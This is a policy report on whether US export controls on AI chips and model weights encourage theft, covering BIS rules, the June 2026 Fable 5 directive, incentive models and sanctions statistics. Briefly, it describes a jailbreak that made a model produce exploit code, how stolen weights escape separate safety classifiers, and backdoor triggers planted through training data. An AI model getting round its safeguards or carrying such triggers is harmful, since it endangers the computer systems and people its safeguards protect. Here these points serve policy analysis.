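# Do stricter controls on AI chips and model weights increase espionage and hacking?

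## The export rules and what there is to steal

Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology can go to certain countries or persons. The United States has used them since October 2022 to limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and in June 2026 it briefly applied them to two AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules. Some predict that these controls will increase theft, because a government or company that can no longer buy the technology will try harder to take it through hacking, recruiting employees or other forms of espionage.

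That prediction raises three questions, whose answers may differ: whether stricter controls lead to more attempted thefts, whether they lead to more successful ones, and whether the companies that hold the technology can improve their protection as fast as attempts grow. More attempts would matter little if the additional ones all failed. Thefts could also become more frequent without any change in the rules, because the technology has become more valuable.

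### What a thief could take

Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how an AI model responds. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the weights and the architecture (the plan by which the model combines those numbers) together make up the entire working model. A paying customer sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, but receives neither the architecture nor the weights, which stay on the provider's machines.

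Whoever copies the weights gets the product of a training run without paying for it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that costs at the leading edge grow by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so the saving keeps growing. The file is modest in size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Loading them for use would take about twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, not counting working space. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn of the theft.

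A thief who stole a model's weights could also avoid some of the safeguards that most customers face. In June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company offered Fable 5 to the general public behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. Because the classifiers are separate programs, someone who held the weights could run the model without them. The only remaining safeguards would be the refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model itself, which further training can weaken. Stolen weights are therefore worth more to an attacker interested in offensive hacking than any number of customer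 accounts.

Anyone with a few dozen good chips could use stolen weights, but the copy does not improve when the company trains a successor, and it does not show how to train one. A thief who wants to train new models needs the methods and code: how to select and prepare data, the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one job, the settings, and the record of which experiments failed. This knowledge stays useful after any single model is out of date, and an employee who changes jobs can carry a good part of it in memory. But it produces nothing without a great deal of computing power, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, the most capable of their time. Stolen methods would therefore help a well-equipped Chinese laboratory a good deal and most other buyers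 hardly at all.

Chip designs depend even more on equipment. A design for an advanced processor is of little use to a country without a factory that can make it, and the factory needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and etching tools that only a few companies build. Manufacturing know-how, such as recipes that raise the share of working chips on each wafer, helps but can't replace the machines. This kind of theft is slow to produce benefits, but they could last the longest, since a country that makes its own advanced chips no longer depends on anyone's export licence.

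Physical chips work as soon as they arrive, with widely available software and no secret information. They also supply the computing power needed to use stolen methods or weights. But each chip adds only its own capacity, and a missing crate of chips is easier to notice than a copied file. The usual way around the rules is smuggling, in which a buyer pays for the chips and conceals their destination. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, copies some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights.

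### Chip controls and the first control on weights

The current controls on chips began on 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the first rule covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, semiconductor manufacturing and supercomputers. BIS revised the rule in October 2023. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) changed the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment again and added to the rules that bring some foreign-made products under American control. These rules did not apply to AI models.

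The first control on models came in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the chip controls to many more countries and added model weights to the export control list as ECCN 4E091. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, if training had taken 10^26 computational operations or more. Models with published weights were exempt. So was any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even above the threshold, so the control would cover fewer closed models as open models improved. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries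 could export weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* lists seventeen partner countries, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites concerns about misuse of AI, including military and intelligence applications, easier development of weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyber operations and mass surveillance. The rule also attached security conditions to storing the most advanced models abroad. It set baseline security obligations, starting on 15 January 2026, for data centres that wanted a standing authorisation to receive chips, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

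The rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 12 May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it, after considerable opposition from allies and the American AI industry. The text still remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

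### Loosening and tightening since 2025

Abandoning the Diffusion Rule was one of several ways the US relaxed its export controls. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended until 9 November 2026 a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. The following month President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, in return for what the law firm Pillsbury describes as a 25 per cent fee for the US government.

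The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 policy into effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau (BIS) now reviews export applications for these chips case by case, where it previously presumed it would deny them. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP, the measure US chip rules use to set thresholds, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for chips as a result, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The buyer must show adequate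 physical security and screen remote users.

China's chip shortage was partly its own choice, at least for chips in the H200's class. Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, although it outperformed the domestic alternatives, to steer demand to Chinese chipmakers, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed version.

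In June 2026 the administration abruptly reversed course. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, a Commerce Department directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling the models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

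The cause was a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, the fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but that report relies on anonymous sources. In both accounts, the government was worried about what outsiders might do with access to the model, and nobody had reported an attempt to copy the weights.

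The legal basis was new. The department used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the requirement to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two departures from earlier practice. First, the letter covered the models themselves, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered weights. Second, the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the department's likely argument weak for the same reason, since a user of Fable sees answers but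 never the weights or the source code. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

The controls lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the department allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of named organisations, on the grounds that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster notice of jailbreaks, joint research and work on a voluntary industry standard.

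### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips rented them in data centres outside China, including some in Southeast Asia. A BIS rule in effect since 19 November 2026 restricts this. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies from a restricted country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The restricted countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and eighteen others, and the rule also covers Macau. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. According to the National Law Review (2026), an operator that begins renting out chips in this way after delivery also needs authorisation.

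The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. In 16-bit calculations, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. Even at that top speed, which no real cluster sustains, a cluster of that size would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule began to control weights. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a frontier model on rented chips, but a much smaller obstacle to running one, since 750 H200 chips could hold more than thirty copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

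The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion to prohibited users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report monthly. The rule also tightens the conditions under which chip factories may make advanced processors for designers from China and some other countries. This makes a stolen chip design less useful to a company that must rely on someone else's factory. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

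BIS's authority to do all this is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it the power it now claims. The House passed that bill, but it has not become law.

The same rule, which mainly tightened the controls on chips, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed category 4E091 from the control list. That category was the only export classification written specifically for model weights, and BIS had never enforced it.

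### Three bills in Congress

Congress may soon go further. In July 2026 senators moved to add three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called this a new escalation in the technology rivalry. Eastland reported for Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to enter the final version of the act.

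The AI OVERWATCH Act would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China and other countries of concern chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200. It would also restrict remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), the bill introduced in April covered deep ultraviolet lithography and advanced etching tools, and gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before the United States acted alone. An earlier draft would have forbidden foreign toolmakers to service restricted machines already in China, but negotiators have since agreed to allow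 it with American permission.

None of the three is law yet. Negotiators expected to publish the full text within days of Scott's approval, and both chambers must still pass the defense bill. Congress has passed this annual bill for half a century, so its prospects are good. The president's position is less clear. He has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, but in November his administration had not endorsed the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* describes a potential showdown between him and Congress.

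Part of the momentum for stricter export controls came from an allegation of espionage. In late October *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials regarded a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive as a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, trace the bipartisan push for stricter controls to the scandal that followed. This report tests whether controls cause espionage, but here suspected espionage helped to produce controls, so a year in which both increase does not show which came first. The relaxations also complicate any simple before-and-after comparison, because a Chinese laboratory could buy chips in early 2026 that BIS would almost certainly have refused it a year earlier.

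### What a control on weights means to a thief

A licence requirement determines when a company that lawfully holds model weights may send them to a subsidiary, a customer or a data centre abroad. It does not directly restrain thieves, and stealing the weights was already a crime before export rules covered them. A control on weights can therefore make theft harder only indirectly, through the security it requires lawful holders to adopt or prompts them to adopt. It may also change how much someone wants the weights.

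The Diffusion Rule's conditions on storage abroad included such a requirement, but they lapsed with the rest of the rule. The June directive had almost nothing of the kind. When Anthropic switched the two models off, customers lost access, but an intruder inside the company's network could still have looked for the same file. The directive did affect insiders, people with authorised access who might misuse it, because it shut out Anthropic's foreign employees. But it excluded them by nationality alone, and the department exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Most of the promises Anthropic made when the controls ended concern testing and jailbreaks. Only the voluntary industry standard, which is to cover security as well as evaluation, could extend to guarding the weights, and Anthropic has yet to work out its content with the government and other companies.

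## Why stricter controls could raise or lower the incentive to steal

A government or company that loses legal access to AI technology has other options besides theft. It can buy the chips that remain legal, rent computing power abroad, smuggle chips, build its own, or train a model on the answers of a better one. It can also use open-weight models, whose weights are published for anyone to download. A stricter rule makes theft more attractive if it weakens these alternatives and less attractive if it limits what the thief can do with the stolen technology, and chip controls do both.

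### The alternatives to theft

*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), an investigation by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, makes the bluntest claim that controls push firms from buying technology to stealing it. It concludes that Chinese firms turn to evasion, deception and unauthorised access where American law meaningfully limits their access to tools, chips or cloud services. But the committee uses "steal" broadly, to cover smuggling and distillation as well as the copying of secret files. It gives one AI case of such copying, that of a former Google engineer convicted in January 2026.

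Chinese laboratories can legally buy only some of the chips they want. They may import chips just under the thresholds, such as Nvidia's L20, and the H200 with a licence, but not the newer Blackwell generation. Until recently, renting gave them access to more advanced chips. The committee cites reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was deploying about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through the cloud company Aolani. The November 2026 rule restricts such arrangements, and BIS now maintains that its rules had prohibited them since 2023, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

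Smuggling fills some of the gap left by export controls. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on relations with China, said the case showed "enormous desperation" for advanced chips, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026).

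Domestic chips are a growing alternative. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026. It is unclear how many chips that means. The House committee cites American officials who thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that supports the controls, puts Huawei's shipments that year at about 800,000, compared with about five million Blackwell chips shipped by Nvidia.

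Laboratories can also use weaker chips more efficiently. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines the published code of Hunyuan-Large, a leading open-weight model by the Chinese company Tencent. Tencent had trained it on the H20, a chip that complied with the American rules, by using less precise numbers in the calculations and spreading the model efficiently over many chips.

### A simple model of the choice

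Suppose that a government is considering one attempt to steal a model's weights. Its net gain from the attempt, compared with the best thing it could do instead, is

pV − k − qF − A

where p is the chance of success, V the value of the loot, k the cost of the operation, q the chance that the victim identifies the thief, F the penalty that would follow, and A the payoff of the best alternative. The numbers below are invented and have no particular unit. In every case k = 5 and qF = 5.

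| Case | p | V | A | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new control | 0.2 | 100 | 8 | 2 |
| Chip control, loot keeps most of its value | 0.2 | 90 | 2 | 6 |
| Chip control, loot loses much of its value | 0.2 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Control on access to models only | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 8 |
| Control on access to models, with better security | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | −2 |

Initially, the expected value of the stolen weights is 20, and subtracting 5, 5 and 8 leaves a gain of 2. A stricter chip control then cuts the value of the thief's best alternative from 8 to 2. If stolen weights are still worth 90, the gain rises to 6. If they are worth only 60, because the thief has too few chips to use them well, it falls to zero. At 70, the gain is 2, so the control leaves the incentive to steal unchanged.

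More generally, a control raises the incentive when the fall in A is larger than p times the fall in V. The fall in V is multiplied by p because the thief gets the loot only if the attempt succeeds, whereas the loss of the alternative is certain. When a company is well protected, p is low, so a fall in V does little to offset the fall in A. But stealing from such a company may still not be worth attempting. If p is 0.1 and V falls to 60, for example, the chip control raises the gain from −8 to −6, which is still negative.

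A control on access to models, such as the directive of June 2026, produces the largest gain in the table. It removes a legal alternative without removing any chips, so stolen weights remain as useful as before. Only better security offsets this (last row).

In this model, a single restriction may change little because A is the payoff of the *best* alternative. If buying chips is worth 8, renting them 7 and using open-weight models 6, a ban on buying lowers A only to 7, because the buyer can still rent. Banning renting as well lowers A to 6, the value of using open-weight models. American rules cannot lower A much further while Chinese companies keep publishing good open-weight models.

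Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining limits on computing power for training, the queries that users may run, and who may reach the most capable systems through the cloud. Its reasoning is that any single control will be circumvented. Combining them would make legal and semi-legal workarounds harder, which would make theft relatively more attractive unless the companies holding the weights also became harder to steal from.

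This simple calculation leaves out at least two things. First, a country can sometimes steal and still keep the alternative. China's intelligence services can break into an American laboratory while Chinese companies buy chips from an American manufacturer. In that case the thief gives up nothing by stealing, so A drops out, and controls affect the decision only through the value of what is stolen, which is higher for a country that has nothing comparable.

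The second is that governments and companies face different penalties. A company with customers abroad could lose its markets, whereas an intelligence service would probably face little more than indictments and protests. The House committee wants to raise penalties, although mainly for breaking export rules. It sees the growing number of violations as a sign of both desperation and failing deterrence, and says the rewards for smuggling AI technology are higher than ever. These explanations correspond to a lower A, a lower qF and a higher V. The rise in violations is consistent with all three, so it can't show that stricter rules were the cause.

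### Do stolen weights replace chips or require them?

The effect of chip controls on the incentive to steal depends largely on whether they raise or lower the value of stolen weights. A chip shortage makes weights more desirable if they can substitute for chips, but less desirable if the two are complements, useful only together.

A laboratory that steals a model's weights does not need the chips to train it, so theft offers those without a large enough cluster a model they could not have made. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that Chinese developers could also evade chip controls by using a stolen model to teach smaller ones, which would need fewer chips to run. The Chinese company DeepSeek has already used its large R1 model to teach reasoning to smaller models. However, the smaller models may not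 keep all of the large model's abilities, and developers must first run the large model to produce the training material.

A country that steals model weights is still limited by chip controls, because it needs chips to run the model. Running a model can take more chips over its lifetime than training it did. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that most AI computing power already goes into running models rather than training them.

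A hypothetical model with 2 terabytes of weights would need 15 H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, just to hold the weights. The working memory for the conversations it is processing brings the total to about 24 chips for each running copy. The November 2026 rule limits remote access to roughly 750 such chips, which could run about 31 copies (750 ÷ 24). That number would be higher if the weights were stored at lower precision and lower if the copies worked on very long tasks, which require more memory.

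The FDD Action briefing estimates that Anthropic's Mythos model, then newly unveiled, needed 25 to 50 of Nvidia's B200 chips to run each copy. At about $35,000 a chip, the hardware for one copy would cost between $875,000 and $1.75 million. Any large intelligence service can afford that, and even a small smuggler could obtain a few dozen chips. The briefing also estimates that the whole project used tens of thousands of chips, perhaps as many as 100,000. At 25 to 50 chips per copy, 100,000 chips could run between 2,000 and 4,000 copies.

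Chip controls therefore do much more to limit the scale on which a thief can use a stolen model than to stop the thief from using it at all. Thirty-one copies, each handling several requests at once, could search for software flaws day and night or assist a weapons laboratory, but they could not serve the office workers of a large country. Chinese companies already struggle to serve users with their own models. According to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, Zhipu AI had to cap daily new subscriptions to its coding product at a fifth of the previous number because demand had overwhelmed its servers. Such a company would gain little by stealing a larger model that needed even more chips per user.

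Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what would happen if AI progress came to depend more on running models for longer than on training bigger ones. Suppose training stopped growing at about the level of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, while the computing power spent on running models grew a hundredfold. A thief would save the cost of training but still pay the full cost of running the model, by far the larger of the two, so theft would be much less appealing as a business. The 750 chips in the example above would do one hundredth as much work. *Scaling inference* reaches a similar conclusion about rivalry between states, that even after a theft, the country with the most chips and electricity might get more out of the same model than the thief.

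Ord makes an exception for someone who needs excellent answers to only a few questions, such as how to obtain a biological weapon. That person can spend heavily on each answer, so more models would be good enough to be worth stealing. His main scenario also assumes that training stops growing, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that costs at the leading edge are still rising steeply.

Chip controls can also lower the incentive to steal weights, because a country with fewer chips can make less use of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's power will come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If power is the product of the two, the value of stolen weights is the number of chips available to run them times the capability gap between the stolen model and the best model the thief already has. Suppose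 controls cut a country's stock of chips by 40 per cent. If the gap stays the same, the value of the weights falls from 100 to 60, and theft is no longer worthwhile in the table above. But the shortage also slows the country's own training. If this widens the gap by half, the value falls only to 90, and the incentive triples. The chip controls most likely to encourage theft are therefore those that hold back a rival's laboratories without much reducing its ability to run models. The November rule, with its limit of about 750 chips, comes closer to this kind of control.

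Some stolen information is useful without AI chips. For example, AI companies now hold lists of unpatched software flaws, which a thief could use on an ordinary computer.

### Lohn on China's mixed incentives

Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). He said those motives grew when the best models began to offer a practical advantage in hacking. The companies that build these models had also accumulated thousands of newly discovered vulnerabilities, which made the companies attractive targets regardless of what their model weights were worth.

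Lohn also argued that secrecy itself can be a reason to steal. In April 2026 Anthropic had not made Mythos available for outsiders to try, so in his view China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. For a government that fears a surprise, that information alone may justify an attempt, even if it has no plan to use the model widely. In the formula, withholding a model removes the option of paying for access and adds to V the value of learning what the model can do. The argument applies whether a company withholds the model by choice, as Anthropic did in April, or a government orders it to, as the directive described by Mayer Brown did for foreigners in June.

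A foreign service could learn a good deal about a model without copying its weights, whether from published tests, from a talkative employee at a partner organisation, or by taking over a partner's account. These methods are often espionage too, but better protection of the weights wouldn't prevent them. After Anthropic released Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a paying customer could test much of what the model could do.

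Lohn also cautions that China may not want what American companies want. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese companies are trying to reach the most users with free models that are good enough. Beijing blocks American AI services with its own internet filters. It fears that an American supplier could cut it off in a crisis, and that a foreign model might carry its maker's political views or a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave. Researchers have shown that 250 planted documents in the training data can be enough to create such a trigger. The fear of hidden triggers should also lower the value of stolen weights, since a thief cannot easily verify that the weights contain none.

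Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the best evidence for his view. After the United States loosened its controls, Chinese officials considered tying imports to purchases of domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that more than 400,000 chips could follow. But according to Lohn, the American commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the permitted chips. Relaxing a control makes buying chips legally a better alternative to theft only if the other government lets its companies buy them, so relaxation may discourage theft less than the formula implies.

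At the same time, Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips in defiance of both governments, and the three leading American AI developers have accused China of training models on their models' answers. This is partly because Chinese laboratories and the Chinese state have different interests, and so would respond differently to a stricter American rule. A laboratory that needs to finish a model this year loses money while it waits for Huawei's chips, whereas the state may accept a shortage now in return for independence later. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that weaknesses in capital, talent and semiconductors increasingly force China to compete by illegitimate means. That claim fits the laboratories better than it fits a state that refuses legal imports.

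### Open models and the rising frontier

Good open-weight models are the strongest reason to think that a thief would gain little. Stout (2026) writes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that even sceptical observers considered Kimi K3 about level with the best publicly available models of early 2026. If a free model is only a few months behind, stealing a better one gives the thief only those months' lead. Banerjee makes the same point in a short post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, and also doubts that a thief could make money by selling access, since a government without large data centres could not match OpenAI's prices.

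However, open-weight models partly depend on the models a thief might steal. Stout reports the White House's allegation that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. If the allegation is right, theft is unnecessary partly because of another form of copying. A crackdown on distillation would then widen the gap between free models and the best closed ones, making the closed models' weights more valuable to a thief.

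A lead of a few months may also be very valuable. A model that finds security flaws is most useful to hackers in its first weeks, before defenders repair those flaws. For AI research, Banerjee imagines a future model that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes its researchers five times as productive. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and perhaps overtake the leader. Open-weight models lower the value of stealing models that companies already sell, but not the value of stealing an internal model like this one, so the likely target shifts to unreleased models.

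The best models would become more valuable even without export rules. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers an American project to build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly everything. China would see such a project as a threat to its security and would have reason to steal its results to keep pace. According to the paper, the project brings no lasting lead if espionage works, and a rival might resort to military action if it fails. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to be another option. An intruder inside a laboratory's network could copy the weights or damage the training run, so better access helps with both theft and sabotage.

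These arguments imply different patterns over time. If the value of the technology drives theft, attempts should increase after major advances, even when controls are loose. If the controls drive it, attempts should rise when Washington tightens them and fall when it relaxes them. The months after the H200 decision don't offer a clear test, because Washington formally loosened its controls while Beijing kept Chinese companies from buying the chips, and AI models improved quickly throughout.

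A thief may also wait because AI models keep improving. Banerjee points out that laboratories would tighten their security after discovering a theft, so an attacker might get only one good chance. The attacker would rather use it on next year's model than on this year's. Stricter controls could then lead attackers to put more effort into gaining a foothold in a company's network without producing any immediate theft.

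### Would more theft mean that the controls had failed?

Supporters of controls accept that restrictions lead to evasion, but deny that this counts against the controls. FDD Action says Beijing would not need black markets if it could buy chips openly. Craig Singleton, one of the experts on its briefing, proposed judging the controls by whether they create friction for Beijing and gain time for the United States.

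The argument is sound as far as quantities go. Suppose a country legally buys 100,000 advanced chips a year and smuggles another 5,000. After a ban, legal purchases stop and smuggling rises to 30,000. Smuggling has grown sixfold, but the country's total supply has fallen from 105,000 chips a year to 30,000. Someone who counted only criminal cases would wrongly conclude that the ban had backfired.

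But evasion alone does not show that controls work either. It shows that people want more than the law allows, which would be true whether or not the controls were effective. Supporters need an estimate of the total amount smuggled, which is hard to make without sales figures from smugglers. Critics also dispute the value of the time gained. Stout agrees that controls can at best buy time, but thinks that they also push Chinese firms to replace American suppliers. FDD Action replies that Xi Jinping's drive for technological independence began before nearly all of the controls.

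Adding up quantities makes less sense for model weights, because a second stolen copy of the same file adds nothing. What matters is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, five attempts give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, and ten give about 18 per cent. A chip control that led to ten attempts instead of five might therefore cut the flow of chips by three quarters and still nearly double the risk of losing a frontier model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the thief could do with the model on the remaining chips.

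The Cold War offers a partial precedent. Western countries controlled exports to the Soviet Union, which ran a large programme to acquire their technology through spying, diverted goods and legal purchases. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter from a 1987 study, judged that espionage was the most valuable of these methods to the Soviet military and that export controls did not effectively deter it. By the Soviets' own estimate, about 70 per cent of the items they acquired in the West between 1976 and 1980 were subject to controls. The share was apparently much the same over the next five years, when controls were stricter. This gives no sign that stricter controls pushed the programme towards controlled goods, although the total number of controlled items acquired could still have grown. Soviet planners expected to satisfy more than 5,000 of their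 requests in the second period, up from about 3,500 in the first.

Even so, the Soviet Union remained about five to ten years behind the West in most of the civilian technologies with military uses that the National Academies examined, and did not appear to be catching up. Its engineers often could not reproduce what its spies obtained, because a copied chip was of little use without the factories, materials and experience used to make the original. That obstacle still protects chip designs, but it does little to protect model weights, which a thief can run without knowing how they were made.

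## Statistical studies of sanctions, embargoes and espionage

Few researchers have tested whether countries under export restrictions steal more technology than they otherwise would. The most direct test is *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* (2026), by Yoo and Lee of Dankook University in South Korea, which compares pairs of countries from 2001 to 2020. It estimates that export sanctions make a country commit about two and a half times as many known acts of cyberespionage against the country that imposed them. The direction of this effect fits the incentive model, in which a buyer turns to theft when the legal alternatives get worse, but the size is much less certain.

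### The Yoo and Lee estimate

Each observation in the study is one country's conduct towards another in one year, so Chinese hacking of the United States in 2010 and American hacking of China in 2010 count separately. There are about 37,000 such pairings a year, or 747,716 observations over twenty years. For each one, Yoo and Lee counted the espionage incidents in the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset, a catalogue of hacking operations between states. They used the Global Sanctions Database to determine whether the victim had export sanctions in force against the attacker. Export sanctions include export controls but are a wider category, and Yoo and Lee recommend that later studies isolate the controls.

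Two hostile countries will probably spy on each other as well as restrict trade, so a simple comparison would make sanctions appear to cause espionage that actually resulted from the hostility. Yoo and Lee try to remove this error with a method called two-stage residual inclusion.

In the first stage, a logistic regression estimates the probability that one country had sanctions on another in a given year. It bases this on whether sanctions were in force the year before, how similarly the two countries vote at the United Nations, how much the target depends on their trade, and how democratic both are. The researchers then subtract this probability from 1 if sanctions were in force, or from 0 if they were not, to get the residual. For a probability of 10 per cent, the residual is 0.9 with sanctions and −0.1 without. The residual reflects whatever the first stage could not predict, which may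 include a hidden cause of both sanctions and spying.

The second stage predicts the number of incidents:

log(expected incidents) = b × sanctions + c × residual + control variables + year

If there is a hidden cause, c should capture its effect, leaving b to measure the effect of the sanctions alone. The equation predicts a logarithm, so e^b gives the multiplier for incidents. In the main model b is 0.927, which gives a multiplier of 2.53, or 153 per cent more incidents. Yoo and Lee also ran five variants of the model. The 95 per cent ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors.

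| Version | b (standard error) | Multiplier | 95% range | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.927 (0.383) | 2.5 | 1.2 to 5.4 | 711,044 |
| Without the residual | 0.948 (0.334) | 2.6 | 1.3 to 5.0 | 711,044 |
| Without adjustment for the year | 0.798 (0.392) | 2.2 | 1.0 to 4.8 | 747,716 |
| Politically relevant pairs only | 1.054 (0.397) | 2.9 | 1.3 to 6.2 | 68,422 |
| Different incident database | 0.672 (0.250) | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.2 | 788,244 |
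| Complete records only | 0.940 (0.447) | 2.6 | 1.1 to 6.1 | 510,244 |

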